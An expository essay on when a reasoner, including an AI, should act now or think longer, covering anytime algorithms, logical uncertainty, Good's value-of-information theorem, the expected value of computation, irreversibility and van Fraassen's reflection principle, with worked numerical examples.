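# Should an AI act now when more thinking might reverse its decision?

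## What does it mean for more thinking to reverse a decision?

A chess program has to choose between move A, which captures a pawn, and move B, which brings the king to safety. After searching eighteen turns ahead, it ranks A first. Its designers have worked out from thousands of earlier positions how often another minute of search overturns a lead this small, and the program has that figure stored. About one time in ten, the extra minute puts B first, usually because the deeper search finds that the capturing piece can't retreat. The board and the rules don't change during that minute, and the opponent only waits, so whatever the program finds already followed from the information it had at the start.

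A *reversal* occurs when further thinking alone changes which action a reasoner ranks first. Any reasoner that works step by step and must act before it has finished can face one. Computer scientists took up the problem in the 1980s for robots that had to move on time. Statisticians and philosophers had encountered it earlier, when they asked how anyone can be uncertain about mathematics. It now also matters in practice for language models, which can spend seconds or hours on a single question.

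To rank two moves at all, the program needs a scale. The usual one comes from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to given ends. Give each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiply that number by the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and add up the products. The action with the largest sum ranks first. In symbols, with $t$ for the time the reasoner has spent thinking,

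$$EU_t(a) = \sum_o P_t(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

Suppose a game-playing program counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If move A has a 50% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a draw, its expected utility ($EU$) is 0.65. If move B has a 40% chance of a win and a 44% chance of a draw, its $EU$ is 0.62, so the program ranks A higher. A reversal occurs between two times if the action with the highest $EU$ at the earlier time no longer has the highest $EU$ at the later time, even though the reasoner observed nothing in between.

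More thinking often changes the estimates without reversing the decision. If the extra minute lowers A from 0.65 to 0.63, the program still plays A. If it lowers A to 0.61, the program plays B. In a position where A led by 0.4, a revision of 0.3 would not change the choice. So the amount the estimates change is a poor guide to how likely a reversal is, unless one also knows the gap between the top two actions.

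### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

The chess program is an *anytime algorithm*, a term that Dean and Boddy (1988) coined in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* for procedures that have an answer ready whenever someone interrupts them. Their example was a robot beside a conveyor belt. Somebody behind a partition, out of view of the robot's camera, puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. Once an object comes into view, the robot has until it reaches the end of the belt to classify it and, in the simplest version, push a button that sends it to the right bin. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But the time available varies, because several objects may arrive close together or the belt may speed up. A classifier that produces no answer until it has run for four seconds can't sort an object that will be gone in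 three.

Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that can be suspended and resumed with almost no overhead, that give some answer whenever they are stopped, and whose answers improve "in some well-behaved manner" as time passes. They drew this improvement as a *performance profile*, a curve that plots the answer's usefulness against the time spent on it. A traditional algorithm has a one-shot profile, which stays at zero until the algorithm finishes, then jumps to its full value. Other profiles climb gradually, and in many of them each extra second adds less than the one before. Their main analysis assumed that usefulness only increases with time.

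If the curve describes an average over many objects, it can rise even when more thinking makes some decisions worse. Suppose the robot classifies 80 out of 100 objects correctly after one second and 90 after two. The extra second may have corrected 15 mistakes but led the robot to put five objects in the wrong bin that it would have sorted correctly after one second. A rising curve is a good reason to allow more time in general, but it doesn't show whether more time will help with the object now on the belt.

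An *anytime reasoner* is a system that gives an answer whenever someone interrupts it, and whose answer may change for better or worse if it runs longer.

Other algorithms, called *contract algorithms*, need to know their running time in advance. A chess program of this type that is given sixty seconds might spend twenty choosing which lines to search and forty searching them deeply. It can use the minute better than a program that has to keep an answer ready throughout, but if someone stops it after fifty seconds, it may have nothing usable.

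Repetition can turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The reasoner runs it with a budget of one second, then again from scratch with two, then four, then eight, and always keeps the answer from the last run that finished. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before the eight-second run ends, for example, nearly fifteen seconds have passed and the longest finished run took four. The same arithmetic applies at every later stage, so after the first second the reasoner always has an answer from a run at least a quarter as long as the one it could have done if it had known when the interruption would come.

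Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are anytime reasoners in a looser sense. They produce text one small piece at a time, and many now write out their working before they answer. Each further piece of working takes more computation. *Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model spends on a question before it answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A user or developer with the right access can stop the working early and have the model answer from what it has written so far.

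Another way to spend test-time compute is to have the model attempt the same question many times and take the most common answer. Answer A may lead three to two after five attempts, and answer B may lead four to three after seven. Neither procedure guarantees a better answer with more computation. Models also usually pick each piece of text partly at random, which a chess program need not do. A second run from the same point may therefore give a different answer, so a changed answer does not always mean that the extra working found anything.

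### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

A reasoner can learn something by thinking even when no new evidence arrives. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, in which case nothing is hidden, but the person has not done the calculation.

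Uncertainty about the coin is *empirical*, because thinking can't show how it landed and someone has to look. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. A person with a pencil and enough patience can resolve it by calculating the digit.

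Most real decisions involve both empirical and logical questions. In chess, which reply an opponent will play is an empirical question, but whether the best reply traps the capturing piece is a logical one, since it follows from the rules and the position. If a language model looks up a web page partway through its working and then changes its answer, that observation may be the cause. If it changes its answer after multiplying two numbers it already had, that is a reversal in the strict sense.

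The standard theory of probability can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the theory in terms of *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A *prior* is the set of credences a reasoner has before new evidence arrives. When the evidence arrives, the reasoner lowers the credence of every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scales up the others until they again sum to 1. This works very well for coins and eclipses.

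But the theory also requires that a reasoner give every logical truth a credence of 1, and never be more confident of a claim than of anything that follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the digit of pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then φ is a truth of mathematics, so it follows from every other statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". The reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the credence in φ must be 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give φ a credence of about 10%, but the theory rules this out whether φ is true or false.

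It also follows that proving a theorem changes nothing. Take any theorem $T$ and any hypothesis $H$. Since $P(T) = 1$,

$$P(H \mid T) = \frac{P(H \wedge T)}{P(T)} = P(H).$$

Learning $T$ does not change the reasoner's credence in $H$. A chess program that followed the theory exactly would have ranked A and B correctly before its search began. It could revise its estimate of the opponent after seeing a move, but never by thinking, because it would already have every conclusion that thinking could reach. Philosophers call this condition *logical omniscience*.

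Nobody meets the condition, and falling short of it may not be a fault. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned to test formulas with truth tables. The teacher writes out Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true whatever p and q are, though few people can see that at a glance. The student starts filling in the table's four rows, gets "true" in the first two, and grows more confident after each. On the standard theory, the student was irrational until they became certain. Pettigrew thinks this is plainly wrong, and it is hard to disagree.

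There is still a serious argument for the verdict. A reasoner whose credences break the rules will accept a series of bets that together are certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Pettigrew's answer, which builds on one the philosopher Ian Hacking gave in 1967, depends on what "certain" means. The student's bets lose in every logically possible world. But the student cannot exclude a world in which one of the rows comes out false until the table is finished, and in that world the bets don't lose. Hacking called the worlds a person has not yet excluded *personally possible*, and on this view a choice is irrational only if some alternative does better in all of them. Thinking is then much like observation, because both exclude worlds.

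This resolves the student's case. But Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rules until a proof arrives leaves open what the probabilities should be before then, and that is when an anytime reasoner has to act.

They trace recognition of the problem back at least to 1950, to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good proposed a weaker standard of consistency that a limited reasoner could meet, and later called the resulting quantity a *dynamic probability*, meaning one that can change through thought alone, without new empirical evidence. His favourite illustration was chess, where a player's estimate of the chance of winning changes as the analysis goes deeper, even though the pieces haven't moved. The subscript in $P_t$ above marks a dynamic probability. For the digit of pi, $P_t(\varphi)$ stays near 0.1 until the calculation is done and then goes to 0 or 1. The chess program's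 0.65 for move A is also a dynamic probability, and a reversal could not happen without such probabilities.

### Three reasons to stop

When thinking can change the probabilities, "think for another minute" becomes an option alongside A and B, and the reasoner can include it in a plan. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe or conclude. "Play A now" is a policy, and so is "search one turn deeper, play B if the capturing piece turns out to be trapped, and otherwise play A". An agent can also choose a policy early and stick to it whatever it concludes later. An updateless agent does this with the policy that looked best given an earlier set of beliefs.

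There are three quite different reasons why a reasoner might act on its present answer although it knows that more thinking could reverse it.

More thinking may not be worth the time and electricity it uses. While an AI thinks, its chess clock may run down, or an object may reach the end of a conveyor belt. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the loss from delay and the price of the electricity.

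The later conclusion may also be untrustworthy. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list as one mark of good reasoning that a reasoner working on a hard problem should expect its future beliefs about the problem to be more accurate than its present ones. Someone who stops because they distrust the later conclusion denies that this holds in their case. Errors are more likely in long arguments. If each of a hundred steps has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the chance that all hundred are sound is only about 37%. A reasoner who distrusts its later conclusions might decline to think further even if doing so took no time or resources.

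The remaining reason depends on how other people react. Two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each would like the other to wait. If one slows down, visibly working out what to do, the other may see this and drive on, and the first driver can no longer choose to go first. That driver's thinking may have been quick, taken little effort and been entirely correct, so neither the effort nor the reliability of the thinking explains the loss.

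## When is another round of thinking worth its cost?

If thinking took no time, used no electricity and provoked no reaction from anyone else, a reasoner that trusts its later conclusions would have no reason to stop early. The argument comes from a theorem about evidence that I. J. Good published in 1967.

### Why free information doesn't hurt on average

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. As *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes it, someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and a different one given that fact and many others about the race. On the theory Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct, because each measures how strongly a particular body of evidence supports a win. Ayer asked why,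 in that case, the bettor should prefer the probability that uses more evidence. Good answered that a bettor who can get the extra evidence for nothing should expect to do at least as well by getting it before betting.

The proof is short. Let the reasoner choose an action $a$ from a fixed list, and let a free observation have exactly one of the results $E_1, E_2, \dots$. Write $EU(a \mid E_k)$ for the expected utility of $a$ once the reasoner has seen result $E_k$. A reasoner who chooses now has to pick the same action for every result, so the most it can expect is

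$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\, EU(a \mid E_k).$$

A reasoner who looks first can pick a different action after each result, and can expect

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_k P(E_k)\, \max_a EU(a \mid E_k).$$

The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Let $a^*$ be the best action now. It is still available after any result, so the best action after that result is at least as good as $a^*$. Each term of $V_{\text{look}}$ is therefore at least as large as the matching term for $a^*$ in $V_{\text{now}}$. Adding the terms gives $V_{\text{look}} \geq V_{\text{now}}$.

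Looking is strictly better if some result with positive probability would make another action better than $a^*$. Otherwise, the observation has zero value.

The guarantee holds only on average. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so without more information they would stay in. Now suppose they can find out for free whether it is raining. If it is, they stay in and get 8. If it isn't, going out averages 10, so they go. Looking first is therefore worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8, or about 9.3, compared with 8 for choosing at once. But on a windy day they correctly learn that it isn't raining, go out and get 6, when they would have had 8 without looking. Looking is still better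 on average because it gains 6 points on a sunny day and loses only 2 on a windy one.

Others had found the central step before Good. Torsell points to a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared two people making the same long series of bets, one with more information about each bet than the other. Torsell illustrates the idea with a bag of coins. On average, the coins land heads half the time, but the red ones land heads 80% of the time and the blue ones 30%, so 40% of the coins are red. Each bet is £1 at even money. A bettor who can't see the colours expects to break even. A bettor who can see them bets on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones, and expects to win £48 over a hundred tosses.

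Hosiasson made some assumptions about how often each kind of case would come up, but Good didn't need to, because the probabilities in Good's proof are the reasoner's own degrees of belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the result in the 1920s, in two pages of notes that stayed unpublished for decades, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved a version in a 1954 book.

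The proof needs other assumptions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990). Gathering information must not change the world in any way that matters, and the same actions must still be available afterwards. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. The reasoner must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then take the action that ranks first. When these conditions fail, free information can do harm, which affects whether a reasoner should trust its later conclusions.

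### From looking to thinking

Skyrms also showed that the theorem depends little on where the new belief comes from. It could come from an experiment, from an experience the reasoner can't put into words, or from thought alone. It does require the reasoner's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If it expects to end up at either 0.2 or 0.6, and thinks these equally likely, it should be at 0.4 now. A sequence of estimates with this property is a *martingale*. The reasoner can't predict which way its next revision will go, but it can gain by planning to change its action if the revision is large enough.

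Calculation can meet this condition, as another of Pettigrew's truth-table examples shows. The formula p → (p → p) needs only two rows. The student starts with a credence of ¼ in each of the four possible outcomes, and only one of them makes the formula a logical truth, so the student's credence that it is one is ¼. That credence rises to ½ if the first row comes out true and falls to 0 if it comes out false. The student considers these results equally likely, so the expected credence after the first row is still ¼, and Good's proof applies unchanged.

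A reasoner who could compute for free would never expect to lose by computing more, but computation is not free. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reissued 2012), Hacking considers a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the standard theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

Suppose a ticket costs £2 and pays £10 if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. At a credence of 10%, buying the ticket loses £1 on average, so the best choice without computing the digit is to decline. Someone who computes it first will buy only if it is a 7, which gives them a 10% chance of an £8 profit, worth 80p on average. Computing the digit is therefore worth paying up to 80p for, even though nine times out of ten it will only confirm that declining was right.

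Pettigrew uses the same comparison to decide when ignorance of logic is a fault. A simple logical truth takes so little effort to work out that anyone who could use it should know it. A complicated one may take more effort than knowing it could ever justify, and then it is rational to remain unsure of it.

### The expected value of computation

A 75-year-old patient in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure, which carries a high risk of cardiac arrest without a ventilator. Or she may be in mild distress, and the ventilator could do harm, because getting a patient with severe lung disease off it can take a long time and exposes her to pneumonia. A computer is slowly calculating the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts. When should the computer stop and make a recommendation?

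Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, used this case to define the *expected value of computation*, or EVC. Let $p_0$ be the computer's present probability of respiratory failure and $p_t$ the probability it will have after computing for a further time $t$. Let $u(a, p, t)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ at time $t$ with belief $p$, including any harm from the delay. Then

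$$EVC(t) = \sum_{p_t} P(p_t)\, \max_a u(a, p_t, t) \;-\; \max_a u(a, p_0, 0).$$

The sum is the value of computing for a time $t$ and then doing whatever looks best. The last term is the value of doing what looks best now. Horvitz and colleagues' rule is to stop when no further computation, however long, has a positive EVC.

Some invented utilities show how the formula works.

| | Respiratory failure | Mild distress |
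|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 80 | 70 |
| No ventilator | 20 | 100 |

The two actions are equally good when the probability of failure is ⅓, and above that the ventilator is better. Suppose the probability is now 0.4, which gives the ventilator an expected utility of 74. Another minute of computation will move the probability to either 0.6 or 0.2, with equal chances. At 0.6, the computer would still recommend the ventilator, with an expected utility of 76. At 0.2, it would recommend withholding the ventilator, with an expected utility of 84. The average is 80, so the extra minute of computation raises expected utility by 6 points, ignoring any harm from the delay.

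In this example, delay harms only a patient who is in respiratory failure and goes on the ventilator late. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If the minute's delay makes late treatment worth $x$ points less to such a patient, the EVC is $6 - 0.3x$. The computer should therefore take the minute unless the delay would reduce the value of late treatment by more than 20 points.

Now suppose that the minute of thinking could only move the probability to 0.45 or 0.35. Both are above ⅓, so the computer would recommend the ventilator either way. Its belief would become more accurate, but its recommendation wouldn't improve, so any harm from the delay would make the extra minute a net loss.

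Horvitz and colleagues tested the approach on an intensive-care network with 37 interlinked variables. Their algorithm kept an upper and a lower bound on the probability and narrowed the gap between them as it ran. In a typical run on a computer of the time, the gap halved about every 36 seconds. For some sample sets of utilities, the estimate could cross the threshold for treatment well before the calculation was complete. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, further calculation can't change the recommendation, so the computer should stop even though the exact probability is still unknown.

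The formula is hard to use. The reasoner has to know how far its beliefs are likely to move in a given time, which Horvitz and colleagues proposed to learn from records of earlier runs, gathered while the machine was idle. It also has to measure the harm of delay on the same scale as the benefit of a better choice. Calculating the EVC itself takes time, which the formula leaves out.

### Choosing what to think about

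A chess program has to decide which line to search next as well as how long to search. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave an account that covers both. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises the version in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. Let $\alpha$ be the action that ranks first now and $\alpha_S$ the action that will rank first after a computation $S$. The value of the computation is

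$$V(S) = E\big[\,U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)\,\big] - TC(|S|),$$

where $TC(|S|)$ is the cost of the time that $S$ takes. The reasoner should repeatedly run whichever computation has the highest value, and take action $\alpha$ once every remaining computation has a negative value.

If $\alpha_S$ and $\alpha$ are the same action, the difference in brackets is zero, so a computation has value only if it might change the action. Because the formula compares both actions using the later estimates, a search that only raises the estimate for the leading move has no value.

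Russell and Wefald assumed that the reasoner knows what each action leads to and is unsure only how good that outcome is. They also assumed that delay is equally harmful whichever action the reasoner ends up taking. This second assumption is reasonable for timed chess, where a minute of thinking takes a minute off the clock whichever move the player chooses. It doesn't hold in the ventilator example, where delay harms only a patient who needs the treatment, so the reasoner there needs the more general form of Horvitz's formula.

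### Why the chance of a reversal is a poor guide

Take an action A that is worth 60 for certain, and an action B whose estimated value is 50. A ranks first. Compare two ways in which an hour of thinking about B might turn out:

| Possible values of B after thinking | Chance of a reversal | Gain if the action changes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (chance 0.25) or 40 (chance 0.75) | 0.25 | 20 | 5 |
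| 62 or 38 (chance 0.5 each) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In both rows B's possible values average 50, as they must if the estimate is a martingale. Where B might reach 80, the reasoner will switch to B a quarter of the time, gaining 20, and otherwise take A as before. This raises its average result from 60 to 65. Where B might reach 62, thinking reverses the decision twice as often but gains only a fifth as much on average. If spending the hour subtracts 3 points, thinking is worthwhile only in the first case, even though a reversal is less likely there.

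With two actions, the expected gain from more thinking is the chance of a reversal multiplied by how much better the new choice is, on average, than the old one. A reasoner who knows only that it has a 50% chance of changing its mind can't tell whether to continue. Likewise, if another minute of search has a one in ten chance of changing the chess program's move, the expected gain from that minute also depends on how much better the new move tends to be.

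Pettigrew discusses people who lock a door, try the handle, leave, and then go back to try it again. A door that held the first time will almost certainly hold again, but going back can still be worthwhile if the walk is short and a burglary would be a disaster. The same reasoning can justify redoing a calculation that is probably right.

Thinking about A can also be worthwhile. Suppose A's 60 is an estimate, and an hour of thinking about A would show that it is worth either 75 or 45, with equal probability. If A falls to 45, the reasoner switches to B at 50 and gains 5, so the average gain from the hour is 2.5. If B is the action that might reach 80, an hour of thinking about B has an average gain of 5 and is the better use of the time.

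### Fredkin's paradox

The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two options seem, the harder it can be to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. Someone may spend an afternoon comparing two nearly identical washing machines but very little time choosing a house.

But options can seem equal for different reasons. The washing machines seem equal because the shopper knows a lot about both and they are much alike. Two job offers may seem equal because the applicant knows hardly anything about either. Suppose A is worth 60 and B is estimated at 59. For the washing machines, more thought might move the estimate of B to 61 or 57 with equal probability, for an average gain of half a point. For the jobs, it might move the estimate to 99 or 19, also with equal probability, for an average gain of 19.5 points.

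More generally, suppose thinking will move B's estimated value up or down by $s$ with equal chances, and B now trails A by $g$. The expected gain is $(s - g)/2$ if $s$ is larger than $g$, and zero otherwise. For a given $s$, the gain is largest when the two estimates are tied, so a near-tie is a good reason to think further if there is still a lot to find out. Fredkin's warning applies when $s$ and $g$ are both small, and the reasoner should then stop thinking and pick either option.

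An AI should allot time to a decision according to how much further thinking could improve it, rather than thinking until one option is clearly ahead. A shopper who waited for a clear lead would spend longest choosing between nearly equal washing machines, where no amount of research will produce one and a wrong choice does little harm. Estimating how much further thinking could help also takes thought, so the AI needs a way to decide when to stop estimating.

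### When one more step looks worthless

To apply their formula, Russell and Wefald needed to know which action each computation would lead to. The action depends on what the reasoner computes afterwards, and the number of possible sequences of computations grows very quickly. So they tried a shortcut, the *single-step assumption*, under which the reasoner values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards.

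The shortcut can go badly wrong. Suppose A is worth 60, B's estimate is again 50, and each step of thinking raises or lowers that estimate by 8 with equal probability. After one step, the estimate is 58 or 42. Both are below 60, so the reasoner chooses A either way and gains nothing from the step. If the step carries any penalty, a reasoner who looks only one step ahead won't take it.

After two steps, B stands at 66 with probability ¼, at 50 with probability ½ and at 34 with probability ¼. At 66 the reasoner switches to B and gains 6, so two steps gain 1.5 on average. The first step is useful because it might bring B close enough for the second to change the decision.

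Valuing the two steps as a block fixes part of the problem. If each step costs $c$, the block is worth taking when $2c < 1.5$, or $c < 0.75$. Horvitz and colleagues' rule allows for this, since it covers every length of further computation and not just the shortest. But a reasoner can do better than commit to both steps. If the first step takes B down to 42, the second can't bring it above 60, so the reasoner should stop and take A. It then takes the second step only half the time, which lowers the average cost to $1.5c$ and makes starting worthwhile whenever $c$ is below 1. At a cost of 0.9 per step, a reasoner who plans to stop after a bad first step should therefore begin, even though it would stop at once under either the one-step test or the block test.

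Such a plan is worth less if someone may interrupt the reasoner, as can happen to any anytime reasoner. If each step lowers the payoff by 0.5, the plan is worth 0.75 on average after both are subtracted, provided the reasoner can count on time for both. If an interruption may come after the first step, the plan is worth starting only when the chance of reaching the second is above 40%. Pettigrew compares such inquiries to a course of dental treatment in which some procedures make things worse before later ones make them better. Starting is sensible only if one is confident enough of finishing and being left halfway wouldn't be too bad.

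Russell and Wefald knew about the weakness, and showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello still soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs judged positions in the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer. So a rule that fails on simple examples can still choose computations well enough to win games. Six years later, Russell still listed the rule's short-sightedness among the field's open problems, according to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers.

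### Acting now and switching later

A reasoner can often start acting while it continues to think, although we have assumed so far that it must finish thinking first. For example, a driver who is unsure which route is best can set off on the more likely one and go on studying the map at the first red light.

Go back to the case where B will turn out to be worth 80 with probability 0.25 and 40 otherwise, while A is worth 60. Suppose the thinking itself is free, but holding off action until it is done costs $d$. Suppose also that a reasoner who has already started on A can switch to B later at a cost $s$, which is less than 20. It then has three plans:

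| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take A and stop thinking | 60 |
| Wait, finish thinking, then act | 65 − *d* |
| Take A now, go on thinking, switch if B proves better | 65 − 0.25*s* |

Taking A and continuing to think always beats taking A and stopping, because the reasoner switches only when the 20-point improvement exceeds the $s$ points lost by switching. It also beats waiting when $d$, the points lost to delay, is greater than $0.25s$, because waiting always loses $d$, while acting now loses $s$ only if further thinking reverses the decision, which has a 25% chance. If $s$ is 8 and $d$ is 3, acting now and continuing to think is worth 63 points, and waiting is worth 62.

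Now suppose that nobody can undo A. Taking A now is then worth 60 however much thinking follows, while waiting is still worth 62, so the reasoner should wait. The advice is now the opposite, even though the values of A and B, the loss from delay and the chance of a reversal are unchanged. When an action can't be undone, waiting is better whenever the loss from delay is less than 5, which is the whole expected gain from thinking.

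In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this effect for the choice of whether to develop a natural area whose value if preserved was uncertain. Claude Henry independently analysed the same kind of choice that year. A planner can postpone development but can't undo it, so developing now gives up the chance to use what people learn later. A planner who replaces each uncertain value with its average ignores this loss and will be too quick to develop. Arrow and Fisher called the omitted amount *quasi-option value*. In the example above, it is the 5 points that a reasoner gives up by taking an irreversible A without thinking first, before subtracting any loss from delay.

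Arrow, Fisher and Henry were considering information that comes from the world. The same arithmetic applies to conclusions reached by thinking, as long as the reasoner's estimates are a martingale. This arithmetic gives a reasoner grounds to think longest before irreversible actions and to act quickly on reversible ones.

Waiting can also be irreversible. Suppose the only downside of delay is a chance $q$ that A will no longer be available when the thinking is done, so that the reasoner has to take B. Losing A does no harm if B turns out to be worth 80, but it leaves the reasoner 20 worse off if B turns out to be worth 40. Waiting is then worth $65 - 15q$, so taking A at once is better if $q$ is above ⅓, even if A can never be undone. The patient who can't breathe faces this kind of risk. The ventilator may be hard to remove, but if her heart stops while the computer is still calculating,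 the decision to wait is much harder to reverse.

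## Should a reasoner trust what it would conclude later?

The calculations so far have assumed that a later estimate is better than an earlier one. When more computing moved the probability of respiratory failure from 0.4 to 0.2, the computer acted on 0.2. A reasoner that expects its later thinking to mislead it shouldn't act on the later estimate, and for such a reasoner, thinking longer can do harm even when the delay itself does none.

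### Expecting to change one's mind

Suppose a mathematician is 70% confident that a conjecture is true and plans to spend the weekend on it. She may be almost sure that her confidence will be different on Monday, but by the averaging rule that makes estimates a martingale, she should expect it to be 70% on average. For any claim $q$, the rule is

$$P_{\text{now}}(q) = \sum_r r \cdot P_{\text{now}}\big(P_{\text{later}}(q) = r\big).$$

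Under this rule, a rise can be more likely than a fall if the fall would be larger. The mathematician might give a 60% chance to reaching 90% and a 40% chance to dropping to 40%, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7.

A reasoner that is very confident now therefore can't consistently expect to become much less confident later. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure it will rain on Friday. That person can't consistently think there is a 20% chance of being only 60% sure in an hour. Even if every other outcome made them completely certain, their expected confidence would be 92%, not 99%. The chance of dropping to 60% can be at most 2.5%. So a reasoner contradicts itself if it is 99% sure that A is the better action but thinks there is a 50% chance that more thinking will make it favour B.

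### The reflection principle

A reasoner can satisfy the averaging rule and still have good reason to distrust its later beliefs. Suppose it is at 50% on some claim and expects to end up at 90% or 10%, with equal chances. Its later estimates average 50%, so the rule holds. But it suspects that thinking makes it overconfident: it believes the claim is true only 60% of the time when it reaches 90%, and 40% of the time when it drops to 10%. Now suppose it can take a bet that wins £1 if the claim is true and loses £2 if it is false. At 50% it declines. At 90% it will accept and, by its present beliefs, lose 20p on average. Since it has a half chance of reaching 90%, thinking first loses it 10p on average, even though it can't predict which way its estimate will move.

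The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition in 1984, which he called *reflection*:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(q \mid P_{\text{later}}(q) = r\big) = r.$$

A reasoner that satisfies reflection is 90% confident in a claim on the supposition that it will later be 90% confident in it. Reflection implies the averaging rule, which says that a reasoner's current credence equals the average of its possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities. The reasoner that gets carried away satisfies the averaging rule but violates reflection, because it is only 60% confident in the claim on the supposition that it will later be 90% confident.

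A Dutch book can exploit the gap. Today the reasoner thinks 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, with the sale cancelled unless its credence reaches 90%. It sells one on those terms. If its credence does reach 90%, it thinks 90p is fair and buys the ticket back, losing 30p whether or not the claim is true. A side bet makes an overall loss certain. The reasoner pays 10p, which it thinks is fair, for a ticket that returns 20p if its credence reaches 90%. It then loses 20p in total if its credence reaches 90% and 10p if it doesn't. Skyrms explains that a reasoner can escape such a series of bets if and only if it satisfies reflection, at least when it might reach only finitely many credences and will know its credence when it gets there.

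But this shows only that the earlier and later beliefs don't fit together, not that the earlier ones are wrong. In Skyrms's example, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. Even supposing that he will soon think the danger very unlikely, he still thinks it likely. He is right to violate reflection in this case. The sensible response is to avoid hearing the song, or to make sure he can't steer the ship if he does.

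### Learning without evidence

Under Good's theorem, free information never lowers expected utility. The theorem originally covered only observations that make some statement certain, but many experiences only change probabilities. A glimpse of a cloth in poor light, for example, might raise the probability that it is green to 0.7. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out how to update on such experiences, and Paul Graves showed that Good's theorem still holds for them. Skyrms's extension of the theorem to pure thought needs only that the reasoner regards the coming change in the way reflection requires.

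A simple choice shows why this is enough. Action A is worth 60 whatever happens, and B is worth 100 if some claim is true and nothing if it is false. With credence $p$ in the claim, the best action is worth the larger of 60 and $100p$. On a graph, this value is flat up to $p = 0.6$ and then rises. Because the line only bends upwards, the average of two points on it is never below the line. A reasoner with credence 0.5 who acts now gets 60. If thinking is equally likely to take its credence to 0.8 or 0.2, it can expect 80 or 60, which averages 70. This calculation relies on reflection, because the reasoner has to agree now that B would be worth 80 if its credence reached 0.8.

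Reflection also implies that a reasoner that knows what it will conclude must already believe it. Skyrms writes, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." If each stage of a long inquiry satisfies reflection, a theorem about martingales implies that the reasoner's credence will converge to some final value with probability 1. A reasoner that trusts itself at every stage can therefore expect many reversals, but not large ones that go on forever.

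### How a logical inductor comes to trust itself

A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. It works like a market in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. The algorithm simulates many trading programs and sets each day's prices so that no fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

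This gives the algorithm a version of the martingale property. Suppose that, for a long list of statements, the price of each share predictably rose between one day and some later day. A trading program could buy each share on the first day, sell it on the second and repeat this for every statement on the list. Its profits would have no limit, so the market can't allow such a pattern to continue. For a suitable list of quantities $X_1, X_2, \dots$ and a later day $f(n)$,

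$$E_n(X_n) \approx E_n\big(E_{f(n)}(X_n)\big),$$

where $E_n$ is the algorithm's expectation on day $n$. A kind of reflection holds too. Ask a logical inductor how likely a statement is on the supposition that it will later give the statement more than 95%, and the answer will be roughly 95% or higher, even if the statement looks unlikely now.

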